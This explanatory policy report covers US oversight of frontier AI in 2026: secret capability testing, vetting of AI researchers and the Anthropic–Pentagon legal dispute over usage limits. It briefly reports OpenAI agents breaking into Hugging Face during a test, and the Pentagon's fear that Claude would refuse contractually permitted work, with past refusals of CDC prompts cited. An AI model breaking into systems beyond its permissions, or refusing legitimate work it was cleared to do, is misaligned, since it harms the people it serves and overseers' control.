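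Under the order, a small group of national security agencies designs a secret benchmark, a standard test of a model's advanced hacking abilities. The director of the NSA decides whether a model has reached the secret threshold and is therefore a "covered frontier model". The government then asks the developer for up to 30 days of access before the model goes to "trusted partners", selected organisations that receive it before the public does. Developers take part voluntarily.

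Officials have good reasons to keep parts of the test secret. A published benchmark could show hostile states which abilities to develop, and companies could train their models to score well on it. But secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside check. Experts at rival nuclear laboratories reviewed each other's secret designs, but the order provides for no comparable review.

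The Federation proposes that FFRDCs such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory or a centre run by the Institute for Defense Analyses should assess the models, while cleared officials keep the final decision. These centres already have cleared staff and secure buildings, and they don't depend on AI companies for money. However, they do depend on government sponsors, and one of the proposed centres works for the NSA, so they would be more independent of the developers than of the agency whose work they were checking.

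### The unpublished framework of August 2026

On 4 August the White House presented its detailed rules for the system to leading companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia. The companies agreed to them, but the administration did not plan to publish them. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, pieced together the main points from sources and other reports.

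The framework reportedly covers closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, if they are among the most capable and pose a national security risk. A source familiar with the briefing said officials had not clearly defined either condition. Several groups of officials would carry out the review instead of a single agency. They would keep a submitted model in a high-security environment and log access to it in detail, and the developer's employees would have limited access.

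Officials asked for models that were nearly ready for release. Testing these would better reflect what the public receives, but it would leave earlier versions unchecked while the company was using them internally. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test that partly involved an unreleased model. A review just before release would have come too late to prevent the break-in.

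Smaller developers objected that only a handful of companies had taken part in the discussions. Some of them release open-weight models, which anyone can download, and the framework appears not to cover such models. That spares their makers the review, but they fear that customers will prefer closed models that seem to have government approval. The framework also appears to leave out open-weight models from Chinese companies, which worry US officials the most.

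Other critics disagreed about the remedy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy group that wants stronger AI rules, argued that a rulebook known only to the companies could not protect the public. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours light regulation, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". Representative Lori Trahan wanted to give oversight to a civilian agency. OpenAI has also supported federal testing of advanced models, possibly through CAISI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

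Companies that wanted early access had a similar complaint, because the government had published no criteria for trusted partners. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* reported that businesses were eager to join but that outsiders found the programme unclear. The Federation of American Scientists wants the government's standards institute to publish criteria based on what an applicant does. The government could do this without revealing the benchmark, because a company can show that it runs a power grid without knowing how officials measure hacking ability.

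### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026 President Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. Clayton told the *Wall Street Journal* that Trump wanted the force to keep the United States ahead of other countries, according to an AFP report in Khaleej Times, *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026).

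The Super Intelligence Force is not a research laboratory, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*. Its leaders include Emil Michael from the Pentagon and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, and it reports to the President and his chief of staff. It will review how the government learns about AI hacks and other incidents, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. It also has 120 days to assess AI's risks and opportunities and recommend what role the federal government should play. If that period began with the announcement, its recommendations are due at the start of February 2027.

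## Which AI scientists may do the work?

Security clearances normally go only to American citizens, so a secret AI project that followed the ordinary rules would have to exclude some of the foreign researchers who helped build the models it would use.

### How many researchers would the rules exclude?

AI companies do not publish their researchers' citizenship, so the available figures only approximate how many are eligible for a security clearance. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* cites an estimate by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, that about 70 per cent of leading AI researchers in the United States in July 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated. That figure includes naturalised citizens and Americans who studied abroad, who are eligible for a clearance, so the share who are ineligible must be smaller.

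A second figure is closer to the legal test. *Building AI Surge Capacity* (2025), a study from the Institute for Law & AI, cites a White House report that non-citizens received 59 per cent of the AI-related doctorates that American universities awarded in 2022. But this figure covers one year's graduates, some of whom have since left the country, and is weak evidence about senior staff.

Chinese citizens face the strictest rules. According to a tracker by the think tank MacroPolo, cited in Just Security, 38 per cent of researchers who published at leading AI conferences in 2024 had taken their first degree in China, up from 29 per cent five years earlier. That figure covers authors worldwide, including those working in China.

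### The bomb project's foreign scientists

The Manhattan Project had no such rule on citizenship. Enrico Fermi was an Italian citizen when he built the first nuclear reactor, and for most of 1942 the United States classed him as an enemy alien. He became an American citizen only in July 1944. Leo Szilard was a Hungarian citizen until 1943. Army intelligence had advised in 1940 against employing either man on secret work, and Groves later tried to have Szilard interned, but Stimson refused. The project accepted members of the British mission on Britain's assurances. One of them, Joseph Rotblat, was still a Polish citizen.

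Citizenship was a poor guide to who would spy on the Manhattan Project. A rule admitting only American citizens would have kept out Klaus Fuchs, the most damaging spy, who was a German-born British citizen. But it would also have kept out Enrico Fermi for most of the project, and it would have let in the spies Theodore Hall and David Greenglass, who were born in New York.

The comparison with today is imperfect, because many of the wartime exiles had fled the governments that the bomb was meant to defeat, whereas a Chinese researcher in California may have no quarrel with the Chinese government, or may have relatives it can put under pressure. That is a reason to examine each person's circumstances, as the wartime project did for some of its doubtful candidates. A president could allow more of these individual reviews now, because the citizenship rule for clearances comes from an executive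 order, not a statute.

### Working around the citizenship rule

The existing exception, a limited access authorisation, allows access only up to Secret. It excludes Restricted Data, intelligence information and anything the United States has not agreed to release to the person's country. A British specialist might still see useful material, but a Chinese citizen would see almost none.

A company can instead set up a separate cleared team. Researchers of every nationality build the general model, and a small group of citizens adapts it for secret work and helps run it on the classified network. OpenAI's promise to send cleared engineers to the Pentagon fits this pattern. The arrangement works best when the secret work is a small part of the job and comes late. But secrecy would limit what the cleared engineers could tell their colleagues. If the government classified the training methods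 or the original weights, foreign researchers would also lose access to their own work.

Faster clearances would help only citizens. The Institute for Law & AI suggests hiring more investigators, running separate checks at the same time and requiring agencies to accept one another's clearances. It also wants consistent rules on past drug use, because some agencies tolerate almost none and others overlook use from several years ago. Interim clearances can save several months, but some agencies restrict them so heavily that holders can do little useful work.

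### Vetting inside the AI companies

Most work at a frontier AI developer is unclassified, so foreign staff can do it without a clearance. Export law may still restrict them, as it can restrict foreign students at universities. In June 2026, an export directive cut off Anthropic's foreign staff from two of the company's models for more than two weeks. Officials had earlier considered barring foreign employees from frontier models altogether, according to *The Information*, but dropped the idea after the industry objected.

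Just Security's article recommends a method that defence and semiconductor companies have used for decades, a "technology control plan". This is a written procedure for who may see controlled technology and under what conditions. At an AI company, the checks would become stricter as the possible damage increased:

- **Most employees** would go through a check of their immigration status and of government lists of restricted people.
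- **Staff who use unreleased models, or test them for weapons and hacking abilities,** would also answer questions about their foreign travel, contacts and finances.
- **The few who could copy the weights or switch off a model's safeguards** would face an investigation similar to the government's own, followed by continuous checks.

The company would also have to record employees' prompts to a model and the model's outputs. An ordinary access log shows who opened a secret file, but a model can produce controlled information that was never in a file.

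California law complicates these checks. An employer that hires an outside investigator must tell the employee what the inquiry covers, get written permission and provide a copy of the report on request. A witness from the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that these requirements can prevent checks for foreign influence, because a company should not show a candidate a counterintelligence assessment.

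The government could help by keeping the sensitive information and giving the company only a recommendation. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, allows agencies to help willing companies vet personnel. Such recommendations would let companies draw on intelligence they cannot collect themselves, but an employee could lose access because of evidence that neither they nor their employer had seen. The article does not propose a way to appeal.

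Vetting also cannot replace a licence where export law requires one. Each application covers one person, who must stay away from the controlled work until officials decide. The exceptions for citizens of partner countries do not cover Chinese citizens, and the rules on military technology set a policy of refusing licences for them. According to the article, companies will therefore probably keep some employees out of certain weapons tests.

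AI companies have begun to hire people with counterintelligence experience. OpenAI has recruited from the CIA, and Anthropic has recruited from American intelligence agencies for "internal risk" jobs that involve watching its own staff, according to a *Financial Times* report relayed in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI's head of corporate security spent nearly 24 years at the FBI. OpenAI also screens off parts of its offices, and Meta keeps its Superintelligence Lab in a building that even senior vice-presidents need permission to enter.

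Anthropic said in its filing for its stock market listing in November 2026 that people using false identities had applied to work there and that it expected more to do so. It also warned that hostile states might pressure staff after they joined. A company has a legal incentive to list every serious risk in such a filing, so the filing does not show how often either happens. None of the companies has published how many applicants it turned away or how many spies it caught.

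### Bringing in civilians at short notice

In some emergencies, such as the theft of a frontier model's weights, the government would need outside experts within days. The Institute for Law & AI studied how the government could hire them, but considered only American citizens. Even the faster hiring routes usually take three to six months, and a clearance can take longer.

| Route | Who can come | Time to hire | Main legal limits |
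|---|---|---|---|
| **Loan under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act** | Staff of universities, non-profits and federally funded research centres | Three to six months, sometimes a year | No company staff; two years, with one extension of up to two more |
| **Expert or consultant appointment** | Anyone | Possibly quick, but the agency must review the role | Cannot do regular employees' work or fill staff shortages |
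| **Schedule A, for a critical hiring need** | Anyone | Possibly days or a couple of weeks | 30 days, with one extension of 30, in any 12 months |
| **Schedule A, for university faculty** | University and college faculty | Usually weeks or months | 130 working days a year |
| **Contract** | Staff of the contractor | Weeks to two months for an order under an existing contract; usually several months or more for a new one | Cannot take decisions reserved for government officials |

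Schedule A is a set of exceptions to the usual competitive hiring process for federal jobs. The government's personnel office can add exceptions without Congress's approval, so it could create one for AI emergencies. Changing the first two routes would generally require a new law.

Pay is less of an obstacle than it looks, because experts can keep their company salary if they give up their government pay or serve as "special government employees", a legal category for people who serve no more than 130 days in a year. An expert's government salary cannot exceed about $163,000 a year, while the best-paid researchers at frontier developers earn millions.

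Company shares are harder to deal with. Suppose an agency asks an OpenAI engineer to help investigate the theft of a rival's model. Criminal law forbids regular and special government employees to work on a matter that would directly and predictably affect their own finances or their employer's. If the investigation could raise OpenAI's value, the engineer might need a waiver before starting. Most of these rules on personal conflicts of interest do not apply to contractors' staff, but the agency must make sure the contractor does not gain an unfair advantage over its competitors.

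The institute mainly advises the government to hire people and give them security clearances before a crisis, then let them keep their normal jobs until it calls them. The plan's main weakness is that it depends on employers. A university can end a staff loan at any time, and an AI company might need its security experts most during the same emergency.

These routes suit a crisis better than a long project. A secret programme lasting several years could not rely on scientists who had to leave after 60 or 130 days. It would more likely employ them through a contractor, as Los Alamos does.

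The government's main programme for longer service, Tech Force, recruits early-career technologists for two years. Companies including OpenAI, Google and xAI support it, and partners nominate some of their own staff for temporary service. FedScoop's *Cisco, Scale AI among new batch of Tech Force partners* reported in June 2026 that Tech Force had made about 200 hires, of whom only around ten had started. *Kupor teases department-specific Tech Force tracks* (Robles, 2026) reported that about 500 engineers had started by mid-November.

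War Force, the Pentagon's branch of the programme, accepts only citizens (Jamison, *OPM, DOW Launch War Force Recruiting Initiative*, 2026). Its engineers serve for up to two years, and their salaries start at $125,776 (Military Times, *Pentagon launches 'War Force' campaign in push for software engineers*, 2026). The Pentagon had recently lost about 7,600 IT employees, so War Force may do more to replace them than to attract people who train frontier models.

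### The reserve of outside experts

NSPM-11 also ordered an "AI National Security Strategic Reserve" of experts from outside government whom agencies could call on. This resembles the institute's most ambitious proposal, in which the government would give members security clearances in advance, train them together, and provide pay and job protection similar to those of military reservists.

The White House memorandum does not say whether members need clearances, whether they must be citizens or whether their employers must release them. It gives the task to the director of the Office of Personnel Management, the government's personnel office, in coordination with the Secretary of Homeland Security.

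The deadline was 3 October 2026, 120 days after the memorandum. By then the director only had to "initiate efforts to establish" the reserve, and a few planning meetings might have been enough. There is no public confirmation that the office did even this, and no sign that a working reserve existed by that date. On 3 December, Wolfram (2026) reported in *Trump team accidentally leaks website for DOGE style AI emergency* that the administration had accidentally revealed a website for a new AI emergency service. If this is the reserve, as seems likely, officials were working on it two months after the deadline but had not announced it.

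### Technologists under military status

A government can also bring technologists into its armed forces, as Groves tried and failed to do with the physicists at Los Alamos. In June 2025 the US Army made four technology executives lieutenant colonels in its Reserve, in a new unit called Detachment 201. They were Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil of OpenAI, and Bob McGrew, who had been OpenAI's head of research.

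The four volunteered to advise the Army for about 120 hours a year and kept their civilian jobs. Critics saw a conflict of interest, because the advisers' companies sold technology to the Pentagon or hoped to. The Army said it would keep them off projects involving those companies. The arrangement gave the Army senior advisers, but it did not test whether working researchers would accept military orders.

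Israel's signals intelligence agency, Unit 8200, used reservists from technology companies to help build a large language model, according to a March 2025 investigation by *The Guardian* with two Israeli outlets, *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call*. The unit trained the model on Arabic phone calls and text messages that it had intercepted in the occupied Palestinian territories. Officers wanted the model to answer questions about the people they were watching. The work sped up after the war in Gaza began in October 2023, when Israel called up large numbers of reservists. The model was still in training in late 2024, and the reporters could not establish whether the unit had started to use it.

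Israel could quickly bring AI engineers from industry into secret military work because most of its Jewish citizens must serve in the armed forces and many remain in the reserve. Former soldiers of the army's Unit 8200 often work in the technology industry, so the army could recall people who already knew the secret work and the latest commercial methods. It did not have to match their salaries or wait months to hire them. The United States has no comparable group of AI engineers with a duty to return, and many of the researchers it would most want are not US citizens.

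A civilian employee who objects to a project can resign, as Rotblat did, but a reservist under orders, as in the Israeli case, may face punishment for refusing. Human rights campaigners objected to the use of Palestinians' private conversations and warned that the model's mistakes could lead to wrongful accusations. The public has no independent evidence of how accurate the model is.

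## What happens when a developer and the government disagree?

An AI developer can refuse secret work altogether, as a civilian scientist can. It can also supply a model but forbid some uses, and in 2026 this led to a legal fight between Anthropic and the Pentagon.

Weapons makers have rarely had that option. Once DuPont had delivered its plutonium, the Army and the President decided what to do with it, and the metal worked the same way whatever DuPont thought. A model's behaviour depends on how its developer trained it, so the developer can keep some influence after delivery. It has four main ways to do so:

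- **Usage terms.** The contract forbids certain uses. The developer can end the contract over a breach, but only if it finds out about the breach.
- **Trained refusals.** The developer trains the model to decline some requests. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency, until Anthropic and its partners arranged suitable access.
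- **Updates.** New models soon overtake old ones, so a developer can make the government's copy less useful by withholding the next version.
- **Staff and software on site.** Engineers who help to run the model may notice a forbidden use, and filtering programs may block it.

Anthropic had less of this control than the public argument suggested. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. Anthropic could not see the military's prompts, and it could not alter a model or shut it down after delivery. A monitoring program gave each prompt a risk score, but it could not block anything, and Anthropic could not see the scores. To change the model, the company had to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers tested before use. Anthropic therefore had no technical way to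 enforce its usage terms or to find out what part Claude had played in an operation.

### From contract talks to a blacklist

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through other companies' platforms. The terms allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. They always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without a human decision. After vetting Anthropic for 18 months, the Pentagon gave it a Top Secret facility clearance while these limits were in force.

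In the autumn of 2025, during talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that existing law did not account for what AI could do with information about Americans, and that Claude was not reliable enough to control lethal weapons. He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services.

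Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Amodei, later said he distrusted Anthropic partly because of the limits themselves. He also accused the company of using the talks for publicity and of growing hostile in the press, and he complained about two episodes. The first was a December meeting at which, by his account, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the limits. Michael treated this as a demand for a role in approving operations, but the court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought anything beyond its usage terms. Allowing exceptions by phone is more flexible than a flat ban, but an officer under attack might not have time to call.

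In the second episode, an Anthropic executive commented to a software supplier about Claude's use in a military operation. Press reports that Anthropic put into the court record identify the operation as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January, according to *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), from the conservative outlet RedState. The record does not show what worried the executive. Amodei told the Pentagon, before it acted against Anthropic, that the company did not object to the use.

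At a meeting with Amodei on 24 February, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers that might compromise military systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the limits. On 26 February Amodei replied publicly that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" accept.

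At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline had passed, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase them out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. He announced the supply chain designation and said that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even on civilian work.

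A four-page memorandum from Michael followed on 2 March. In it, he warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. Hegseth signed the designation on 3 March. On 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about new contract wording and wrote, "I think we are very close here". The Pentagon's chief information officer ordered the removal of Anthropic's products the next day.

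### Two laws, two rulings

Hegseth had relied on two procurement laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. The laws' definitions of a supply chain risk differ by a few words.

| | Section 3252 of the military code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| **Source of the risk** | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| **What they might do** | Sabotage a system, maliciously add functions or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
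| **Court** | Federal district court in northern California | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| **Decision** | For Anthropic, 27 August 2026 | For the Pentagon, 25 September 2026, by two votes to one |

In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures in March and ruled against most of them in August. By then the government had largely abandoned its claim that Anthropic could access a model after it was deployed. It conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings people cannot fully inspect. It still argued that it could not trust Anthropic, because the company might secretly train its views into a model before delivering it.

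Lin found that officials had punished Anthropic for criticising them, which violated the First Amendment. Nobody in the government had mentioned a supply chain risk until the dispute became public, and officials attacked the company's "arrogance" and ideology in their announcements. They gave Anthropic no chance to respond before they acted. Lin ruled that the company was not an "adversary" and that Hegseth had no legal power to stop contractors from doing unrelated business with it. The Pentagon could still choose another supplier.

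On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit had already refused to suspend the second designation. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage the military's AI supply during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The second designation therefore stayed in force after Lin's ruling. On 3 September, Michael said publicly that Anthropic was still a supply chain risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026).

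Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the September opinion, and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. They reasoned that Anthropic "manipulates" Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks, because this changes how the product works. The 2018 law required no bad motive, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The judges had "no reason to doubt" the company's "noble intentions", but thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Claude would refuse work the contract allowed, as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reported. They also rejected the free speech claim because they thought the Pentagon had acted in response to Anthropic's refusal of contract terms.

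Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

Both rulings can stand because they interpret different laws. The Pentagon may remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department. The September ruling does not ban Anthropic from the rest of the government.

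The courts disagreed more directly about motive. The timing and tone of the announcements are strong evidence that officials wanted to punish Anthropic. But the Pentagon had objected to the two limits in private for months, so it also had a reason to stop using Claude that did not depend on the company's public statements.

The appeal court's reading of "manipulate" could apply well beyond Anthropic, since other developers also train their models to refuse some requests. In its petition for a rehearing, Anthropic argued that the law would now presumptively cover "every government contractor", according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. That may be exaggerated, because the Secretary must also find that national security requires the exclusion and that no milder measure would work. But these requirements offer suppliers little protection if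 judges defer heavily to the Secretary. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, adds that the court relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, although Congress's own words described different threats.

Anthropic filed its petition for rehearing on 13 October. The government opposed it on 18 November, saying that the case raised no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). By 20 November the full court had not announced a decision. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought a rehearing likely because the court had reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are a small basis for a forecast.

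Anthropic told the California court that the full set of measures could cost it between half and all of its defence-related revenue and reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than 100 business customers had contacted it with worries about the designation. The company produced the revenue estimates itself for a lawsuit, and Lin's order kept some of the measures from taking full effect.

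### What OpenAI and Google accepted

OpenAI signed its classified agreement on the day of Trump's announcement. Its published account lists limits much like Anthropic's: its models may not be used for mass domestic surveillance, to direct autonomous weapons or to make automated high-stakes decisions about people. But the contract allows "all lawful purposes", and its clause on autonomous weapons applies where law or Pentagon policy already requires human control. After criticism, the parties added a clause against intentionally using the models for domestic surveillance of Americans.

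A limit tied to Pentagon policy could weaken if officials change the policy. OpenAI replies that its contract refers to the laws and policies in force when it signed, so later changes would not loosen the limits. A court might have to decide whether the contract's wording prevents that.

OpenAI also relied on technical controls, whereas Anthropic had relied on contract terms. In principle, OpenAI's filtering software and cleared staff gave it more practical influence over how its models were used than Anthropic had. Amodei called the arrangement "safety theater" in a leaked memo to staff, though he was criticising a competitor that had just won the Pentagon's business. Outsiders cannot tell who was right while the contract's oversight section remains secret.

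Less is public about Google. *The Information* reported in April that its classified agreement allowed the models to be used for any lawful government purpose. The agreement reportedly said the models were not intended for mass domestic surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but gave Google no right to veto lawful operations. If the report is accurate, the clause states the parties' intent and leaves the Pentagon to apply it. Hegseth's January order makes it likely that the other companies on the classified networks also accepted "any lawful use".

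### What NSPM-11 requires

On 5 June, while both cases were pending, Trump signed the national security memorandum NSPM-11. Under the White House text, agencies must ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can prevent the use of an AI system the military depends on, disable or degrade it, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval.

The rule covers a company's capabilities as well as its actions, so a hidden switch for turning off a model would break the rule even if the company never used it. How the rule applies to safety measures is less clear. OpenAI controls filters that can block a request, and it may need approval to change them materially. A trained refusal also blocks requests, but the government can test for it before accepting the model, and the developer cannot change it afterwards. The memorandum does not mention either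 case.

As far as the law allows, agencies must end their contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" against the memorandum's policies. The requirement also covers these companies' work as subcontractors. Agencies may terminate "for convenience", which normally means paying for work already done, or "for default", which treats the company as having broken the contract and can leave it owing money. An agency head can grant an exception for up to a year, for example to allow testing or sharing information on threats, but must report it to two of the President's advisers within 30 days.

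The memorandum does not define how many incidents make a pattern, or whether openly refusing a contract term counts as one. It also directs agencies to buy advanced models from several suppliers, which would reduce the harm any one company could do by withdrawing.

NSPM-11 forbids unlawful surveillance and makes commanders responsible for protecting civil liberties, but gives nobody a right to enforce it in court. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the civil liberties group Electronic Privacy Information Center, said the memorandum only "pays lip service" to these protections. The memorandum also gave the Pentagon 90 days to revise its policy on autonomous weapons. *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), from the law firm Crowell & Moring, warned that the revision could radically change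 the American approach to AI in war. Such a revision could test OpenAI's claim that its contract preserves the old policy.

### Compulsion and export controls

Hegseth never carried out his threat to use the Defense Production Act. The Act, passed in 1950 during the Korean War, lets the government require a company to accept its orders and fill them before anyone else's. But the Commerce Department's rules allow a supplier to reject an order if it does not supply the item, or if the buyer will not meet the supplier's regular terms of sale.

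Anthropic could have used both exceptions, arguing that the two limits were among its regular terms and that it did not sell an unrestricted Claude. The government could have answered that Anthropic had already dropped most of its restrictions for the Pentagon, so removing two more clauses would not create a new product. Forcing the company to retrain the model without its refusals would have been harder to justify, because that product did not yet exist. No court has decided these questions for AI. The threat still hurt the government's case in California, where Lin observed that Anthropic could hardly be both essential to national security and a danger to it.

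Export controls worked faster. When the export directive of 12 June 2026 barred Anthropic's foreign staff from two of its models, the company responded by suspending both until the end of the month. Whatever officials intended, the directive interrupted the company's own research and commercial business, which losing a military contract would not do directly. The main export control statute also exempts most decisions under it from the ordinary rules for challenging an agency in court. A developer could still bring a constitutional claim, but might lose weeks of business before a judge heard the case.

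The government also needed the company. In April, Anthropic briefed senior officials on Mythos and then gave government partners access to it. According to news reports that Lin cited, the National Security Agency (NSA) and NASA began using it while the Pentagon was still trying to remove Claude. A developer with a much better model than its rivals has some bargaining power even after a public break with the government.

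### Employees as a third party

Employees have also tried to influence how governments use their work, as the Chicago scientists did with their petition in 1945. The best-known case at an AI company involved Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to analyse drone video with AI. Google had a contract to help. In 2018 thousands of its employees signed a letter saying the company should not be in the business of war, and about a dozen resigned.

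Google announced in June 2018 that it would not renew its Maven contract. It then published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that broke international norms. The protest changed Google's policy for several years, but Maven continued with other companies, including Palantir. Google dropped the pledge on weapons and surveillance in February 2025.

In February 2026, hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter urging their companies to refuse the uses that Anthropic had refused. Some employees of both companies, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit. In the California case, 38 people working on AI argued that the sanctions would discourage experts from discussing the technology's risks. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics work, resigned in March over the company's agreement with the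 Pentagon.

In April, hundreds of Google employees wrote to their chief executive, Sundar Pichai, asking him to reject all classified work. They argued that harmful uses could occur on a secret network without their knowledge. Google went ahead with its agreement.

The Google staff who protested against Maven in 2018 had two advantages: the project was a small part of the company's business, and they could learn enough about it to object. Secrecy now keeps most employees from learning how the military uses a model on a classified network. Researchers could still threaten to leave, as the Los Alamos recruits did when they refused to become soldiers. But Groves could not replace those physicists, whereas the Pentagon had several companies willing to supply a model. One company's staff would therefore have less influence over the military's choices than over their employer's.

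### Who should control use?

People who want elected officials to decide argue that the public can hold them accountable. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can change the law or withhold money, but the public did not choose Amodei and cannot dismiss him. They also argue that commanders need to know in advance that a system will work. If every developer set its own limits, officers would have to follow different rules for each model, and executives might write those rules badly or for commercial reasons. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling in Anthropic PBC*, a statement for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier keeping control over lawful uses of a system that a military mission depends on.

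This argument holds only if the law sets adequate limits and someone can enforce them. The executive branch usually decides first what is lawful. For secret programmes, it may be years before a court or the public learns of the decision, and voters cannot hold officials to account for a programme they don't know about. The law may also be out of date. American agencies can buy from commercial brokers some personal data that they might need a warrant to collect themselves, and AI makes it much easier to combine such data into a profile of each person.

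A supplier's claim to refuse rests partly on ordinary freedom of contract. Anthropic's lawyer told the appeal court that the government could choose not to buy Claude if it did not meet the government's needs, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Developers may also know more than their customers about how a model fails. Amodei based his proposals partly on Claude's "edge cases, and failure modes". If the government punishes a company for saying its product is unsafe for a task, other suppliers have a reason to keep quiet about faults in their own. Trade associations told the California court that their members feared similar treatment without any findings or process.

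A developer's right to refuse is easiest to defend when the government has other suppliers, as Hegseth said it did. If only one company could supply a model that the military needed to defend the country, its refusal would come close to the veto he complained about, and the case for compelling the company would be stronger.

The two principles conflict less than the dispute suggests. The Pentagon could stop buying Claude, and Anthropic could decline the Pentagon's terms, without either overruling the other. The government had a reason to go beyond cancelling its own contract, because other contractors had built Claude into products they sold to the military. That reason supports keeping Claude out of military work, but not Hegseth's attempt to cut Anthropic off from contractors' civilian business.

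Congress could settle the dispute over domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons by writing limits on both into law. "All lawful uses" would then exclude whatever Congress had banned, and the limits would apply to every supplier's model.

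## What arrangements have been proposed for a secret government AI project?

Anthropic and the Pentagon fought over the use of a model that Anthropic had already built with its own money. Several proposals would change who builds the most capable models. They can be ranked roughly by how much of the work would move to the state, from companies building the models while officials influence them from outside, to a single project under government direction taking over.

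Most of these proposals are advocacy from think tanks, a consultancy and individual writers, though one of the best known is presented mainly as a forecast. The two official texts are a 2024 recommendation from a commission that advises Congress and an amendment that the House of Representatives adopted in July 2026. By early December 2026 the government had not announced a centralised AI project.

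### Private companies under growing government influence

Some writers use the term "soft nationalisation" for a process in which the government gradually gains control over AI companies without taking them over. The process follows no single plan. The American government already has several of the powers it would need, through Pentagon contracts, voluntary classified testing, export rules and the Defense Production Act.

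None of these powers lets officials choose which model a company trains next. The government could seek more influence by buying shares. In 2025 it took a stake of about 10 per cent in the chipmaker Intel, but agreed not to take a board seat.

This approach is quick because officials can add one measure at a time under existing laws and drop it if it fails. Companies also keep their staff and commercial customers. But each step is small and relies on a different legal power, so Congress may never have to decide whether it wants the combined result.

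### A national AI laboratory

A second option is to give the government more experts and leave the companies alone. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes that the Commerce Department sponsor a new federally funded research and development centre (FFRDC), which an outside organisation would run. The laboratory would develop better ways to measure what AI models can do, help to write international standards, look for security weaknesses and advise on which models and chips need export controls.

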